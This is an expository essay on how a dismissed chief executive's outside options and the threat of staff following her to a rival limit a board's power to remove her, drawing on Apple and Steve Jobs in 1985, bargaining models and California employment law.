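# A dismissed leader's outside options and the threat to take talent to a rival

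## The right to dismiss a leader and the power to use it

A company's board of directors appoints its chief executive and can normally dismiss that person. The consequences are harder for the board to control, because the dismissed leader may join or found a competitor and colleagues may go too. If directors expect those losses to outweigh the gains, they may keep a leader they would rather replace. Removal power, meaning a board's legal right to dismiss the leader, is therefore effective only if the board can bear the consequences of using it.

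A firm's power to use its right to dismiss a leader depends largely on each side's outside option, which is what economists call the best position a party can obtain if the present relationship ends. A chief executive has a good outside option if several competitors would hire them tomorrow, and a poor one if their knowledge is worth little elsewhere. The firm's outside option is how well it would do under the best successor it could find.

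### Apple and Steve Jobs, 1985

In early 1985 Steve Jobs was chairman of Apple Computer, which he had co-founded, and its largest shareholder, with 11.3 percent of the stock. He also ran the Macintosh division, so he reported to the chief executive, John Sculley, while chairing the board to which Sculley reported. Jobs had recruited Sculley from PepsiCo two years earlier. Macintosh sales fell about 50,000 short of the Christmas target of 150,000 machines and then kept falling, and the two men began to quarrel.

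In *Behind the Fall of Steve Jobs*, Uttal (1985) reconstructed the quarrel between Jobs and Sculley from the accounts of anonymous insiders. On April 11 the board decided that Jobs would give up the Macintosh post, but nobody set a date. In May Jobs tried to have Sculley removed instead. He asked four of his managers hypothetically whether they would stay with him if they had to choose, and all four said yes without much enthusiasm. Sculley heard of the plan almost at once and confronted Jobs in front of the executive committee on May 24. A week later Apple announced a reorganization that left Jobs with the title of chairman but no operating job.

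That summer Jobs sold about a fifth of his shares for roughly $20 million. On Thursday, September 12, he told the board that he planned to start a company to make computers for higher education. He and the board later disagreed about what else he had said. Gray and Miller (1985), in *Apple Chairman Jobs Resigns, Citing Firm's 'Hostile' Response to New Venture*, reported a statement by the vice chairman, A. C. Markkula, that Jobs had promised the new company would not compete with Apple and had implied that he would recruit none of Apple's key people. Jobs told Pollack (1985), in *Jobs Resigns as Apple's Chairman*, that he had indicated some Apple people would come with him and had offered to resign, and that the directors had asked him to stay and wanted to buy 10 percent of the new company.

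On Friday, September 13, Jobs named five employees who were leaving with him, among them Apple's director of education marketing and some key engineers. Apple's directors were furious, and by the following Tuesday newspapers were reporting that they might remove him as chairman. He resigned that day. In his resignation letter, *I am but 30 and want still to contribute and achieve* (Jobs, 1985), he asked the company to make clear that the decision was his. The board had taken away his operating role in May, but he gave up the chairmanship himself, though probably only days ahead of a vote. People often describe the episode as a firing, and the Los Angeles Times (1988) wrote of his "removal as chairman".

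Apple sued on September 23. Pollack (1985), in *Apple Sues Ex-Chief Over Computer Venture*, reported that Apple accused Jobs of breaching his duties by planning a competitor and recruiting for it while still chairman. It also accused him and Richard Page, one of the engineers, of misappropriating confidential information. Apple wanted more than $5 million in damages, a ban on the use of its information, and a ban on luring its staff away to obtain that information. It did not ask the court to stop Jobs from forming the company, as his lawyer pointed out.

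Apple and Jobs settled Apple's suit on January 17, 1986, on terms reported in *Steven Jobs Settles Suit Filed by Apple* (Pollack, 1986). Jobs's new company, NeXT, could not sell computers before July 1, 1987. For two years, any machine it sold had to be more powerful than Apple's and run different system software. Apple could inspect prototypes and take complaints to an arbitrator. Jobs agreed not to hire Apple employees for six months or solicit them for a year.

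These terms probably restricted NeXT very little. Jobs had not planned to sell a machine before the autumn of 1987, and he had always meant to build something more powerful than Apple's products. Gray (1986), in *Apple Computer and Jobs Reach Pact Barring Sale of New Machine*, added that Apple would have only 30 days for its inspection. Trade-secrets experts considered this a coup for Jobs because such inquiries could last months. Apple's general counsel said the company had achieved its objectives.

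### Whom a board answers to, and why staff may leave

A board is a small group of people who are legally responsible for running a company and usually hand the daily work to officers such as the chief executive. In Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, a company's affairs are "managed by or under the direction of" the board (Delaware Code, *§ 141. Board of directors*). Each director is a fiduciary, which a Lumen Learning textbook chapter on corporate management defines as someone "to whom power is entrusted for another's benefit".

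In a business corporation, the directors answer to the shareholders. Under the same Delaware section, holders of a majority of the voting shares can remove a director with or without cause, with some exceptions. For example, if directors serve staggered terms, shareholders usually need cause. A nonprofit corporation has no shareholders, so its directors answer to its members if it has any. If it has none, there may be nobody who can vote the directors out.

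Officers are much easier to remove than directors. In California, they "serve at the pleasure of the board", subject to any rights under an employment contract, unless the company's articles or bylaws provide otherwise (Public.Law, *Corporations Code section 312*). Public.Law's *Corporations Code section 5213* has the same wording for nonprofits. A contract may therefore make a dismissal expensive, for example by promising severance pay, but still leave the decision to the board.

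The distinction between an office and a board seat slightly delayed Jobs's departure from Apple in September 1985. *It's Final* (Eckhouse, 1985) reports that Apple returned his first letter because he had resigned as chairman without mentioning his seat as a director, asked for a second letter, and accepted his departure only on September 19.

Nobody seriously disputed that Apple could take Jobs's job away. Jobs himself told *Newsweek* that year, in an interview that Poynter (2014) later excerpted, that he respected Sculley's "right to make that decision". Nor could he have voted the directors out. After the summer's sales he held about 9 percent of the stock, which Sculley considered too little for a successful takeover. (A founder with a majority of the votes is in another position altogether, since that founder can replace the board before the board replaces the founder.)

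Just as a board may dismiss a leader, ordinary employees may quit. California's Labor Code, as printed in Justia's *CA Labor Code § 2922* (2024), lets a job with no fixed term end "at the will of either party on notice to the other". An employee may therefore quit simply out of loyalty to a departed boss. Officers may also resign at any time. When a board dismisses one person, everyone else at the company may resign in response.

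Employers try to narrow that freedom by contract:

- A non-compete agreement is a contract term that bars a person from working for or founding a competitor for a time after leaving. The UK government's *Reform of non-compete clauses in employment contracts* (2025) describes such clauses in much the same way.
- A non-solicitation agreement bars a person who has left from recruiting former colleagues or courting former clients.
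- Garden leave is a paid notice period in which the person stays employed, does no work and may not join a competitor. Northridge Law's *Proposals for reform of non-compete clauses in employment contracts* recommends it to employers as a way to distance someone from the business before a competitor can have them.

These terms are meant to prevent both the loss of one person and the lift-out, in which one employer hires a working team, usually with its leader, from another. Someone who has promised only not to solicit former colleagues can still, in principle, hire one who applies unprompted. Apple's settlement closed that gap for six months by barring Jobs from hiring any Apple employees, then barred only solicitation for the next six months.

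### What a departure costs, and whom

A leader's departure can have four effects, and a firm may suffer one of them badly while hardly noticing the others.

A good outside option makes dismissal less painful for the leader. Jobs had $20 million in cash and about 5.5 million remaining shares, and he had been talking about a new research outfit of his own since at least the early summer. He was plainly upset, but he was in no danger of idleness or poverty. This doesn't harm the firm directly, but it makes the threat of dismissal less effective as discipline, because a leader with somewhere to go has less reason to give way.

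A firm that dismisses its leader loses the leader's services. An outside option can make the loss more complete, since a demoted leader with nowhere else to go might stay on in a smaller job. Uttal reported that Apple still hoped to retain Jobs in the summer of 1985, when he was promoting the Macintosh in French universities and looking into sales in the Soviet Union, but that hope had ended by September.

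How much Apple lost is hard to judge. In the Los Angeles Times' *Bitter Split at Apple Comes to Light*, Sculley said the company ran better without Jobs. Apple was expected to make $12 million to $15 million that quarter, after losing $17.2 million in the previous one. But Sculley was not a neutral witness, and the earlier loss came from $40 million of one-time costs for layoffs and factory closures, so the comparison is very weak evidence about Jobs. A single quarter's results also couldn't show whether Uttal was right that Apple would need, in the long run, the kind of breakthrough products Jobs cared about.

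Competitive harm is the loss a firm suffers because a departed leader works for or founds a competitor, separate from the loss of the leader's services. If Jobs had retired, Apple would have lost his work but suffered no competitive harm. Instead he set out to make computers at NeXT for universities, one of Apple's fastest-growing markets. The harm was slow to arrive. In September 1988 NeXT's first workstation was 18 months overdue, according to the Los Angeles Times. But by then IBM, Apple's great rival, had agreed to pay tens of millions of dollars to use NeXT's software on its own workstations, according to Fortune's *How Steve Jobs Linked Up With IBM*.

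A firm can also lose the staff who follow a dismissed leader. This loss hurts the firm even if they join an unrelated business, and it adds to the competitive harm if they join a rival. Analysts told Pollack that Apple's officials worried less about competition from Jobs than about how many more people he would take from a company already depleted by layoffs and resignations. By January he had hired six more.

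The sequence of events in September fits that reading. On the Thursday the board knew that its chairman was founding a computer company, and it saw no reason to seek his resignation. On the Friday it learned about the five employees, and a week later it held a special meeting to authorize the lawsuit. The loss of five people probably doesn't explain the whole reversal. The directors also believed that Jobs had deceived them, and some of the five knew about important research projects. Page had been designing what Apple called a next-generation computer. When people with that sort of knowledge leave, the loss of staff is hard to separate from the competitive harm.

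Apple could withstand all this. It had an estimated $190 million in cash and no long-term debt. Sculley was already chief executive, so Apple didn't need to find one, and Jean-Louis Gassée, whom he and Jobs had both courted as Jobs's eventual replacement at the Macintosh division, had taken over product development. Five or even eleven departures were few for a company that had just laid off 1,200 people. Apple's power to remove Jobs was effective in 1985 more because of its cash and its other managers than because of corporate law.

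The decision looks worse over a longer period. In December 1996 Apple announced that it would buy NeXT for $400 million, and Jobs returned with the company (Reisinger, 2016, *Steve Jobs Sold NeXT to Apple 20 Years Ago Today*). Apple was also buying a software business, so the price doesn't measure what it had lost through his absence. But a board considering a dismissal will usually look a year or two ahead, and some of the consequences may take a decade to appear.

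### Why the threat can work without being carried out

Suppose the directors of some other company, one with less cash and no obvious successor, think their chief executive is doing a poor job. They also expect that if they dismiss her, she will open a competing firm within the month and twenty of the best engineers will join it. If the loss they foresee looks larger than the improvement they hope for, they do not vote. She keeps her post, though she may never have made a threat or even known that the directors were discussing her.

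Such a board acts on its expectations about loyalty, which can be badly wrong in either direction. When Jobs asked his four managers in May whether they would stick with him, all of them agreed. When he tearfully announced on May 24 that he was resigning, one of them, the engineering director Robert Belleville, quit on the spot, while the others tried to talk Jobs out of leaving. A director who had taken the four answers at face value would have overestimated the immediate damage. In September, the company's leaders underestimated it. Company sources told Gray and Miller that directors and top executives were stunned to find engineers with access to important research among the five.

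Apple's case, however, does not show deterrence. The board had been urging Sculley to assert himself since December, and he put it off for months, but Uttal attributes the delay to his caution about reorganizing and his concern for Jobs's feelings, not to fear of a competing company.

Clear examples of deterrence are bound to be scarce, because a vote that directors never take leaves no lawsuit or newspaper story. The public cases are mostly those in which a board judged that it could bear the loss, as Apple's did, or learned after acting that it could not, as OpenAI's did when it dismissed its chief executive in November 2023 and took him back within days. Counting such cases will understate how often the threat matters. It will also miss the boards that keep a leader and give him or her more money or freedom to avoid a conflict. Bargaining theory addresses how much a leader can extract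 this way, starting from what each side would have if they parted.

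## How an outside option becomes leverage over a board

A board that is thinking of dismissing its leader has to compare what the firm would be worth afterwards with what it is worth now. Let S be the firm's value under the best successor the board can find, and L its value under the present leader. Let D be the loss if every employee left, d the share of employees who actually leave, and C the competitive harm. Dismissal pays if

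S − dD − C > L

The value under a successor (S), minus the loss from departing staff and the competitive harm, has to exceed the value under the leader (L). The gap between S and L already includes the loss of the leader's own services, so that loss needs no separate term.

A hypothetical firm is worth 70 under its leader and would be worth 100 under a successor. Losing all its staff would cost it 60, and losing some of them would cost it proportionally less. If the dismissed leader would retire, the firm faces no competitive harm, so the board weighs only the gain of 30 against the cost of staff departures. These are equal when 30/60, or 50 percent, of the staff leave, which is the break-even departure share. Dismissal increases the firm's value if fewer than half leave.

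Now suppose she would join a competitor instead and do 20 of harm there. That leaves only 10 of the gain, so the break-even departure share is 10/60, or about 17 percent. The general formula is (S − L − C)/D. If the competitive harm reached 30, the share would fall to zero, and the board would gain nothing by dismissing her even if every employee stayed.

In practice, losses don't rise evenly with the number of departures. The first people to leave may be the ones the firm most needs, and if a tenth of the staff accounts for half of the 60, losing that tenth cancels the whole gain even without a competitor. Competitive harm probably also grows with the number of people who follow the leader. If the leader would do 5 of harm alone and 45 with the entire staff, the break-even departure share is 25 percent.

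A board also does not know d in advance. Suppose the directors see an 80 percent chance that 5 percent of the staff will leave and a 20 percent chance that 90 percent will. The average is 22 percent, which is above 17 percent, so a board that decides by the average keeps the leader, even though the odds are four to one that hardly anyone would have followed her.

The same calculation gives the most a leader can take from a firm without losing her job. If the board expects half the staff to follow her to a competitor, dismissing her would leave the firm worth 100 − 30 − 20 = 50, compared with 70 if she stays. She could therefore cost the firm up to 20 in extra pay or pet projects before the directors would do better to dismiss her.

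### When an offer from elsewhere changes the bargain

How much of that 20 she gets depends on how she and the board bargain. Many economists who study bargaining hold that a job offer changes the bargain only if it is better than what she would get by staying. They call this the outside option principle.

Suppose a chief executive and her company can make $10 million a year together and nothing apart. They take turns proposing how to divide it, and every delay costs both of them a little. If they are equally patient and the delays are short, they settle on about $5 million each. *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining* (Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein, 1989) surveys such models and explains this result.

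A rival then offers her $4 million. She can threaten to take it, but if the company ignores her she still does better by staying for 5, so the company can safely ignore her. If the rival offers $7 million, she really would go. The company has to pay her 7 and keeps 3, which is better than nothing, and it has no reason to pay more than 7. (At 11 she leaves, since the two of them make only 10 together.)

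Economists had often used a different rule, in which each side gets the value of its outside option and the two split the rest. Under that rule, an offer of 4 would raise her pay to 7, and an offer of 7 would raise it to 8.5. Binmore, Shaked and Sutton (1989), in *An outside option experiment*, compared the two rules' predictions in the laboratory, and the outside option principle did well. The older rule makes sense for a leader who could collect the 4 during the talks, for example by consulting, because delay would then cost her less.

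Patience is a separate source of leverage. In the models that Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein survey, if the company discounts the future at twice the leader's rate, she gets about two-thirds of the total, instead of the half she would get if they were equally patient. A leader with $20 million in cash, as Jobs had in 1985, can wait longer than a company whose customers are getting nervous.

The company also has an outside option, which is to replace its leader. According to Watson's *On the Outside-Option Principle with One-Sided Options*, when either side can walk away, the two divide the total as they otherwise would, except that neither accepts less than it could get by leaving. Suppose they would otherwise split 10 equally, but the company could make 9 under a successor. The company would then insist on 9, leaving the present leader with 1. But if she would take engineers and clients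 with her, the company might make only 3 under a successor. That is less than the 5 it gets by keeping her, so it no longer has a credible threat to replace her, and her share goes back up to 5. She has no better job offer, so all of her extra leverage comes from the damage her departure would do to the company's outside option.

An outside offer too poor to win a leader a raise may still protect her job. If her job is worth 5 to her and the offer is worth 4, she cannot credibly threaten to quit. But if the board dismisses her, the offer becomes her best remaining option, so she takes it and the competitive harm follows.

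The principle depends on the rules of the talks. In the standard model, a party can leave only after hearing and refusing an offer, so the other side always has a last chance to save the deal. A leader might instead be able to make a final demand and resign as soon as the board refuses. Binmore and colleagues, citing work by Shaked, note that such a game has several equilibria, or sets of mutually consistent plans. The other side believes the threat and gives way in some of these equilibria but not in others.

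Other models also leave the outcome fairly open. In *Bargaining Foundations for the Outside Option Principle*, Abreu and Manea studied a seller facing two buyers, which can represent an executive with two would-be employers. If she is worth 10 to one and 4 to the other, the principle implies a price of 5, but Abreu and Manea found equilibria at every price from 5 to 10, some with costly delay. In *On the role of outside options in wage renegotiation*, a worker with a superior outside offer may end up with anything from the value of that offer to the entire surplus, and may leave. The theory is therefore a better guide to what a leader with a strong offer will refuse than to what she will get.

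People don't always demand as much as their bargaining position allows. Anbarci and Feltovich (2017) ran an experiment in which, about a quarter of the time, one person could get more than half the total by failing to agree. Subjects still responded less to the strength of their position than theory predicts. A chief executive with lawyers and a compensation consultant may push harder, but directors who assume she will demand as much as she can get could overestimate what they must pay to keep her.

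### What the company cannot keep

A company can own machines, patents and buildings, but it cannot own its employees' skills, which economists call human capital. In their 1991 working paper, *A Theory of Debt Based on the Inalienability of Human Capital*, Hart and Moore worked out what this costs an investor. The journal version came out in 1994.

In their model, an entrepreneur has a profitable project but too little money, so an investor funds it in return for a series of payments. Both know for certain what the project will earn and what its equipment would earn in other uses. The entrepreneur can walk out at any time. If that happens, the investor can seize the equipment and any cash the project has just produced, but cannot touch the entrepreneur's savings or make anyone work. The two may then negotiate a new deal, with roughly equal bargaining power.

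If the entrepreneur walks out, the investor gets either what the equipment would earn elsewhere or half of what the project would earn if it continued, whichever is larger. A promise to pay the investor more than that isn't believable, because the entrepreneur could walk out and bargain the payments down.

In one of Hart and Moore's examples, a project earns 10 in each of three periods, or 30 in all. If the equipment would earn 4 per period elsewhere, the investor could get 12 by seizing it, which is less than half of 30, so the investor gets 15. If the equipment would earn 6 per period elsewhere, seizing it would bring in 18, so the investor gets 18. This is the outside option principle again, with the investor holding the option. In the first case, suppose the project costs 20 to start and the entrepreneur has 2. The entrepreneur needs another 18, but no investor will put in more than 15,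 so the project never begins, although it would have made a profit of 10.

Hart and Moore point out that the investor could bring in a new entrepreneur instead of auctioning the used machines. The value of that alternative is what the machines earn minus the newcomer's pay. A board looking for a successor is in a very similar position.

They also assume that the entrepreneur can earn nothing without the equipment, which makes the entrepreneur weaker than most real leaders. If the entrepreneur whose investor gets 15 could earn 17 elsewhere over the same three periods, the investor would have to settle for 13 under the outside option principle.

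Hart and Moore's investor can recover the equipment, but an advertising agency or a research laboratory may own very little worth seizing. Rajan and Zingales (1998), in *Power in a Theory of the Firm*, consider sources of power other than ownership. They assume, as earlier economists had, that contracts cannot cover everything that matters. A firm can still decide who gets access to a critical resource, which may be a machine, an idea or a talented person. They argue that access can motivate people better than ownership does, because access gives people power only if they make the right investment in working with the resource, whereas ownership can discourage them from specializing.

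Rajan and Zingales (2001), in *The Firm as a Dedicated Hierarchy*, ask how an entrepreneur can give employees with access to a valuable resource a reason to protect it rather than steal it. They assume that a bigger firm has a very large marketing advantage and so takes a disproportionate share of the customers. Employees who have specialized in working for the firm find it hard to switch and tend to stay. This keeps the firm large, which makes it unattractive for newer colleagues to leave and compete. Rajan and Zingales conclude that firms built on physical capital will have tall hierarchies and promote by seniority, while firms built on human capital will be flat and will either promote people or push them out.

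What the staff have specialized in matters a great deal to a board considering dismissal. A departing leader can take staff who have specialized in working with her, but those who have built their careers around the firm's technology or brand are hard for her to move.

Rajan and Zingales illustrate the second possibility in *The Influence of the Financial Revolution on the Nature of Firms* with the advertising agency Saatchi & Saatchi. American fund managers controlled 30 percent of its shares, according to an account from Chicago Booth, the University of Chicago's business school. Institutional investors disliked the agency's direction and tried to discipline its chairman, Maurice Saatchi, by cutting his pay. He left and took key executives and some important clients with him. The departing executives and the Saatchi brothers founded a rival, M&C Saatchi, which soon won many important accounts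 from the old firm and left it seriously damaged.

Rajan and Zingales argue that clients and associates had grown used to working with Saatchi and would have been much less productive without him. They also argue that his pay, which might have looked excessive by industry standards, was reasonable given his power. The shareholders could enforce their rights over the legal entity, but a sizeable part of the business was free to leave.

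The example calls for some caution because Rajan and Zingales picked it to fit their theory, and the agency, whose investors were already worried about its direction, might have lost some of those clients anyway. But it illustrates all the terms of the dismissal inequality. The investors may have been right that they were overpaying their chairman and still have lost more through the departures and the new competitor than they could have saved on his pay.

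Rajan and Zingales also argue that easier access to finance had made such departures more likely, because managers who once depended on a parent company for money could now raise it themselves and buy equivalent equipment. They cite Amar Bhide's finding that the founders of 71 percent of the Inc 500, a list of young and fast-growing American firms, had exploited an opportunity created by their previous employer. Because that figure covers only successful new firms, a board can't use it to estimate what fraction of its own managers would leave or how many of them would succeed.

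### Why employees may leave together

An employee deciding whether to follow a dismissed leader has to guess what everyone else will do. A firm that keeps most of its people is probably still a good place to work, but one that has lost half of them may soon collapse. Likewise, a new venture that attracts only a handful of people may never get started.

| | Few colleagues leave | Many colleagues leave |
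|---|---|---|
| Stay | 10 | 2 |
| Leave | 3 | 7 |

If employees all expect few departures, they stay, because staying is then worth 10 to each of them and leaving is worth 3. If they all expect a mass exit, they leave, because leaving is then worth 7 and staying is worth 2. Either expectation is self-fulfilling, so employees may all leave for fear of being left behind, even though they would all be better off if everyone stayed.

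Let p be the probability an employee assigns to a mass exit. Staying is then worth 10 − 8p on average, and leaving is worth 3 + 4p. Leaving is better when 12p exceeds 7, or when p is above about 58 percent. Below that, she stays even if she likes the old leader and thinks the board behaved badly, unless her loyalty is strong enough to change the payoffs.

If another company guarantees every employee a job worth 8, however many others come, leaving is better than staying once p exceeds 25 percent. A fairly mild worry about the firm is now enough reason to leave.

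Most of that drop comes from protecting the person who leaves when few others do. If the guarantee raised only the 7 to 8, the threshold would fall from 58 to 54 percent, whereas raising only the 3 to 8 would lower it to 29 percent. A promise to hire people however many others leave therefore lowers the threshold far more than a slightly better salary at a venture that needs many people to join.

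Rajan and Zingales describe a similar problem for a virtual exchange, a firm that lets other people trade. Traders want to be where they expect other traders to be. Rajan and Zingales argue that giving traders shares in the exchange rewards them if it succeeds and strengthens the expectation that it will. Employees' shares could work in the same way. Suppose an employee holds shares that are worth 3 if she stays and the firm holds together, and nothing otherwise. Staying now pays 13 if the firm holds together and 2 if it falls apart, and her threshold for leaving rises from 58 to 67 percent. A mass exit is still possible, since an employee who expects the others to leave still gets 7 by leaving and only 2 by staying. Rajan and Zingales acknowledge that a firm held together by expectations is fragile in this way, because a misstep gives competitors an opening just as its unity is failing.

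If departures tend to be all or nothing, as the model suggests, the break-even departure share of 17 percent becomes the highest chance of a mass exit that the board can accept. That is far below the 58 percent chance at which an individual employee would leave. A board may thus back down over a 20 percent risk while most of the staff still think a mass exit won't happen and have no plans to leave.

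### Signatures and resignations

Employees who want a leader back may sign a letter threatening to resign, as most of OpenAI's staff did in November 2023. Signing is a much smaller sacrifice than resigning, because a signer keeps her salary and may get what she wants without leaving. An employee may also find it more awkward to refuse if nearly all her colleagues have signed.

Bargaining theorists test such threats by asking whether the person would still want to carry out the threat after the other side had ignored it. For an employee with the payoffs in the table, that depends on how many colleagues she then expects to leave. If she puts the chance of a mass exit at 40 percent, she may willingly sign and then stay. A count of signatures is therefore likely to overstate departures.

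A board still can't simply ignore the letter, because the threat may be enough even if most signers don't mean it. Suppose 90 percent of the invented firm's staff have signed. With no competitor in view, the firm can bear the loss of half its staff, so the dismissal fails only if more than 56 percent of the signers would actually leave. With a competitor that does 20 units of harm, it fails if about 19 percent would.

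The letter may also change what the staff believe. An employee who expected 40 percent of her colleagues to leave may expect 70 percent after seeing hundreds of names. Some people who signed without intending to resign then find that they would rather go. The size of this effect depends on what employees can infer from the names. If everybody knows that signing carried no risk, a long list shows that the leader is popular but reveals less about who would give up a salary. The list is more alarming when the signers have a firm job offer, because each then knows that her colleagues can afford to leave.

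### Leaders who go quietly

Although a good outside option can make a leader harder to dismiss, it can also make dismissal easier, because she loses less by leaving. Suppose her job is worth 10 to her. If her best alternative is worth 2, she would give up as much as 8 in money, time and reputation to keep the job, perhaps by hiring lawyers, lobbying shareholders or asking staff to protest. If the alternative is worth 9, she would give up no more than 1. She may also accept a smaller severance payment, and directors who have worked with her for years may find it easier to vote against her if she will clearly be fine.

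The invented firm shows how to weigh the two effects against each other. Suppose a leader with poor prospects would put up a fight costing the firm 15, and a tenth of the staff would leave, costing another 6. The firm would be worth 79 if the board dismissed her, compared with 70 if it kept her. If she could instead move to a well-paid post in another industry, she wouldn't fight, and the firm would be worth 94 after her dismissal. If her good offer came from a competitor, she still wouldn't fight, but competitive harm would cost the firm 20, leaving it worth 74. If a fifth of the staff followed her to the competitor rather than a tenth, the firm would be worth 68, and the board would do better to keep her.

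A good outside option makes it easier for a board to dismiss a leader when the fight it prevents would have harmed the firm more than the competition and extra departures it causes. This is likely when the leader can retire comfortably or move to another industry, and when employees depend more on the firm than on her. The option is more likely to deter the board if her best offer is from a direct competitor, or if investors will back a new firm where her colleagues can do the same work.

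A board can underestimate the harm from a smooth exit, because a fight hurts the firm at once, while a new competitor such as NeXT may take years to do damage. Jobs's plans for a new company probably made the chairmanship easier for him to give up, but they also led Apple to sue him.

The leader's leverage also depends heavily on whether, and how soon, she can legally take the competitor's offer. A contract that bars her from the industry for a year may prevent most of the competitive harm, but it also takes away the good alternative that would have made her willing to leave without a fight.

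## What the law lets a dismissed leader do, in California and elsewhere

A chief executive dismissed by a California company can usually start work for its closest competitor immediately, even if she signed a promise not to. Courts in most other American states and in England will enforce such a promise if its terms are reasonable. The competitive harm a board has to expect therefore depends partly on where its leader works. But some ways of leaving are unlawful even in California, so a board that cannot stop a leader from competing may still be able to sue over how she went about it.

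### California's ban on non-compete agreements

Section 16600 of California's Business and Professions Code voids any contract "by which anyone is restrained from engaging in a lawful profession, trade, or business" (California Legislature, *2024 California Code*, 2024), but only to the extent of the restraint, so the rest of an employment contract survives. The rule dates from 1872, according to the law firm WSGR, and its core wording was still in force on October 6, 2026, when Vaquill AI (2026) copied it from the legislature's website.

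It was long unclear whether the ban covered a clause that closed off only a small part of someone's trade. Federal judges hearing California cases had allowed such "narrow restraints". The question reached the state's highest court in the case of Raymond Edwards, a tax accountant in Arthur Andersen's Los Angeles office. His contract let him practise anywhere, but for 18 months after leaving he could not do the same kind of work for clients he had recently served, and for a year he could not solicit any client of the office.

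In *Edwards v. Arthur Andersen LLP* (2008), the Supreme Court of California held that these terms were void and that section 16600 had no exception for narrow restraints. Wickham and Sims, in *Mixed Bag*, called the decision a turning point because it rejected a long line of federal cases. A board therefore cannot get around the statute by narrowing the restraint. Even a chief executive's promise not to join one named competitor for three months would be void.

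The main exceptions are for owners. Someone who sells a business can make an enforceable promise not to compete with it, and a partner leaving a partnership or a member leaving a limited liability company can make a similar one. A founder who sells her company and stays on to run it may therefore be bound by such a promise, although the same promise from a hired chief executive would be unenforceable.

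Two further sections took effect on January 1, 2024. Section 16600.1 made it unlawful even to put a non-compete clause in an employment contract, and gave employers until February 14 of that year to notify affected staff in writing. The California Legislature's *California § 16600.5* (2023) makes a void clause unenforceable "regardless of where and when the contract was signed". An employer that tries to enforce one commits a civil violation. Employees can sue for damages or a court order, and WSGR adds that those who win can recover their legal fees.

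Neither section was in force in November 2023, when OpenAI, a San Francisco company, dismissed its chief executive. Section 16600 and the Edwards decision already applied, and they were enough to let a leader who had worked in California under a California contract join a rival. Governor Newsom had signed an amendment writing Edwards into section 16600 the month before, but Horvitz & Levy (2023) pointed out that, by the bill's own terms, this did not change existing law. The 2024 sections mainly helped people with contracts from other states and gave employees a clearer way to challenge noncompete clauses.

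### What a leader has to leave behind

Even a dismissed leader who may compete with the company may not use its trade secrets. In *Diodes, Inc. v. Franzen*, a 1968 case, the California Court of Appeal held that directors, officers and employees who learn trade secrets at work may not later use or disclose them to the employer's detriment. This duty continues after dismissal. To count as a trade secret, information must be valuable because it is not generally known, and the company must make reasonable efforts to keep it secret.

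The best-known recent dispute of this kind involved Anthony Levandowski, a leading engineer on Google's self-driving cars. He left in January 2016 and, with other former Google engineers, founded Otto, a self-driving truck company that Uber bought that year for $680 million. In February 2017 Google's self-driving project, by then a company called Waymo, sued Uber, alleging that Levandowski had taken confidential files with him. The judge ordered him to stop working on the disputed technology during the case, and Uber fired him. Uber settled for about $245 million soon after the trial began. Levandowski later pleaded guilty to one count of stealing trade secrets and was sentenced to 18 months in prison, but President Trump pardoned him in January 2021 before he had served the sentence.

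Google could not have stopped Levandowski from founding Otto merely because Otto was a competitor. But the judge's order kept him away from the work Uber most wanted from him, so for a time it worked much like a non-compete agreement. To get such an order, a company needs to identify particular information and produce some evidence that the person took it. This can take a while, and Waymo sued more than a year after Levandowski left.

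Much of what makes a former leader dangerous to a company isn't secret. The Restatement of Agency, an influential summary of American law, exempts the special skill an employee acquires on the job from the duty of confidentiality, and a chief executive's standing with her staff isn't confidential information either.

### Recruiting colleagues while still in office

A leader may not use her position to help a competitor hire the company's staff. The leading California case concerns Judson Glen, the president of Bancroft-Whitney, a San Francisco publisher of law books. In 1961 a New York competitor, Matthew Bender & Co., was planning a western division and wanted him to run it. That September, Glen told Bender's president that about a dozen editors might come with him.

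Thomas Gosnell, the president of Bancroft-Whitney's parent company, heard that Bender might be trying to hire the editors and went to San Francisco in October. Glen told Gosnell that he himself would be the first to know of any raid and would presumably report it. Gosnell also proposed raising the editors' salaries to make them harder to hire away, and Glen persuaded him to delay half of the increase until after January 1.

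In early December Glen took two managing editors and the company's treasurer to a hotel in Carmel, where they signed contracts with Bender. Glen had brought an index card for each of the 56 editors, showing the editor's name and salary. He and the managing editors went through the cards, picked 14 people to invite and suggested what to offer each. Bender's lawyer warned that solicitation by Bancroft-Whitney's own people could lead to a lawsuit, so a Bender employee made the calls. On December 15 Glen and 16 others resigned, though three of them soon changed their minds.

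In *Bancroft-Whitney Co. v. Glen* (1966), the Supreme Court of California reversed a trial judgment that had cleared all the defendants. It held that Glen had breached his fiduciary duty, and that Bender and its president were also liable because they had cooperated in the breach and benefited from it.

The court accepted that Glen could look for another job, and even prepare to compete, while he was still president. An officer must disclose such preparations only where silence would harm the company. The court faulted Glen for misleading Gosnell, giving a competitor a selective list of staff with their unpublished salaries, and helping with the recruiting. It declined to decide whether each act would have been a breach by itself, but it had no doubt that passing on the list was.

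Glen argued at trial that he wasn't thinking of a raid by Bender when he reassured Gosnell, because he would no longer be president when it happened. The court rejected this argument because he had done the work while in office. It distinguished earlier cases in which people had resigned before offering jobs to their former colleagues. It also distinguished a case in which a company had discharged an officer, who opened a new business several months later, and a close friend then resigned to join him.

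Apple's complaint in 1985 that Steve Jobs had recruited for NeXT while still chairman followed the same lines as Bancroft-Whitney's.

### Hiring people away after leaving

Once a leader has left, the law is much more permissive. Daniel Hanlon and Colin Greene resigned without notice from Robert Reeves's law firm on June 30, 1999, and set up their own practice. That evening they began asking Reeves's key employees to join them. Within 60 days, nine at-will employees had left, six of them for the new firm.

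In *Reeves v. Hanlon* (2004), the Supreme Court of California held that merely offering a job to another firm's at-will employee is lawful. The former employer can recover damages only if the recruiter induced the employee to leave through an "independently wrongful act", meaning one that some other legal rule forbids. The court quoted Judge Learned Hand, who warned in 1918 that a stricter rule would hurt employees who could earn more elsewhere and employers who could make better use of them. Cooley's *Pleading Tortious Interference Claims in California After Ixchel* (2021) explains that in 2020 the court extended the requirement to at-will contracts generally, including those between businesses.

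Hanlon and Greene lost their case. Before resigning, they had printed confidential contact details for 2,200 clients, and Greene had erased many computer files. The court accepted that they had done this partly to disrupt the firm's relations with its staff, even though they offered no one a job until after they resigned.

Hanlon and Greene had also misused Reeves's client list. California law lets people who change jobs announce the move, even to clients on a former employer's confidential list, but they may not use the list to solicit business. Hanlon and Greene had telephoned clients directly, and their written announcement led many to believe that Reeves had died or closed his firm.

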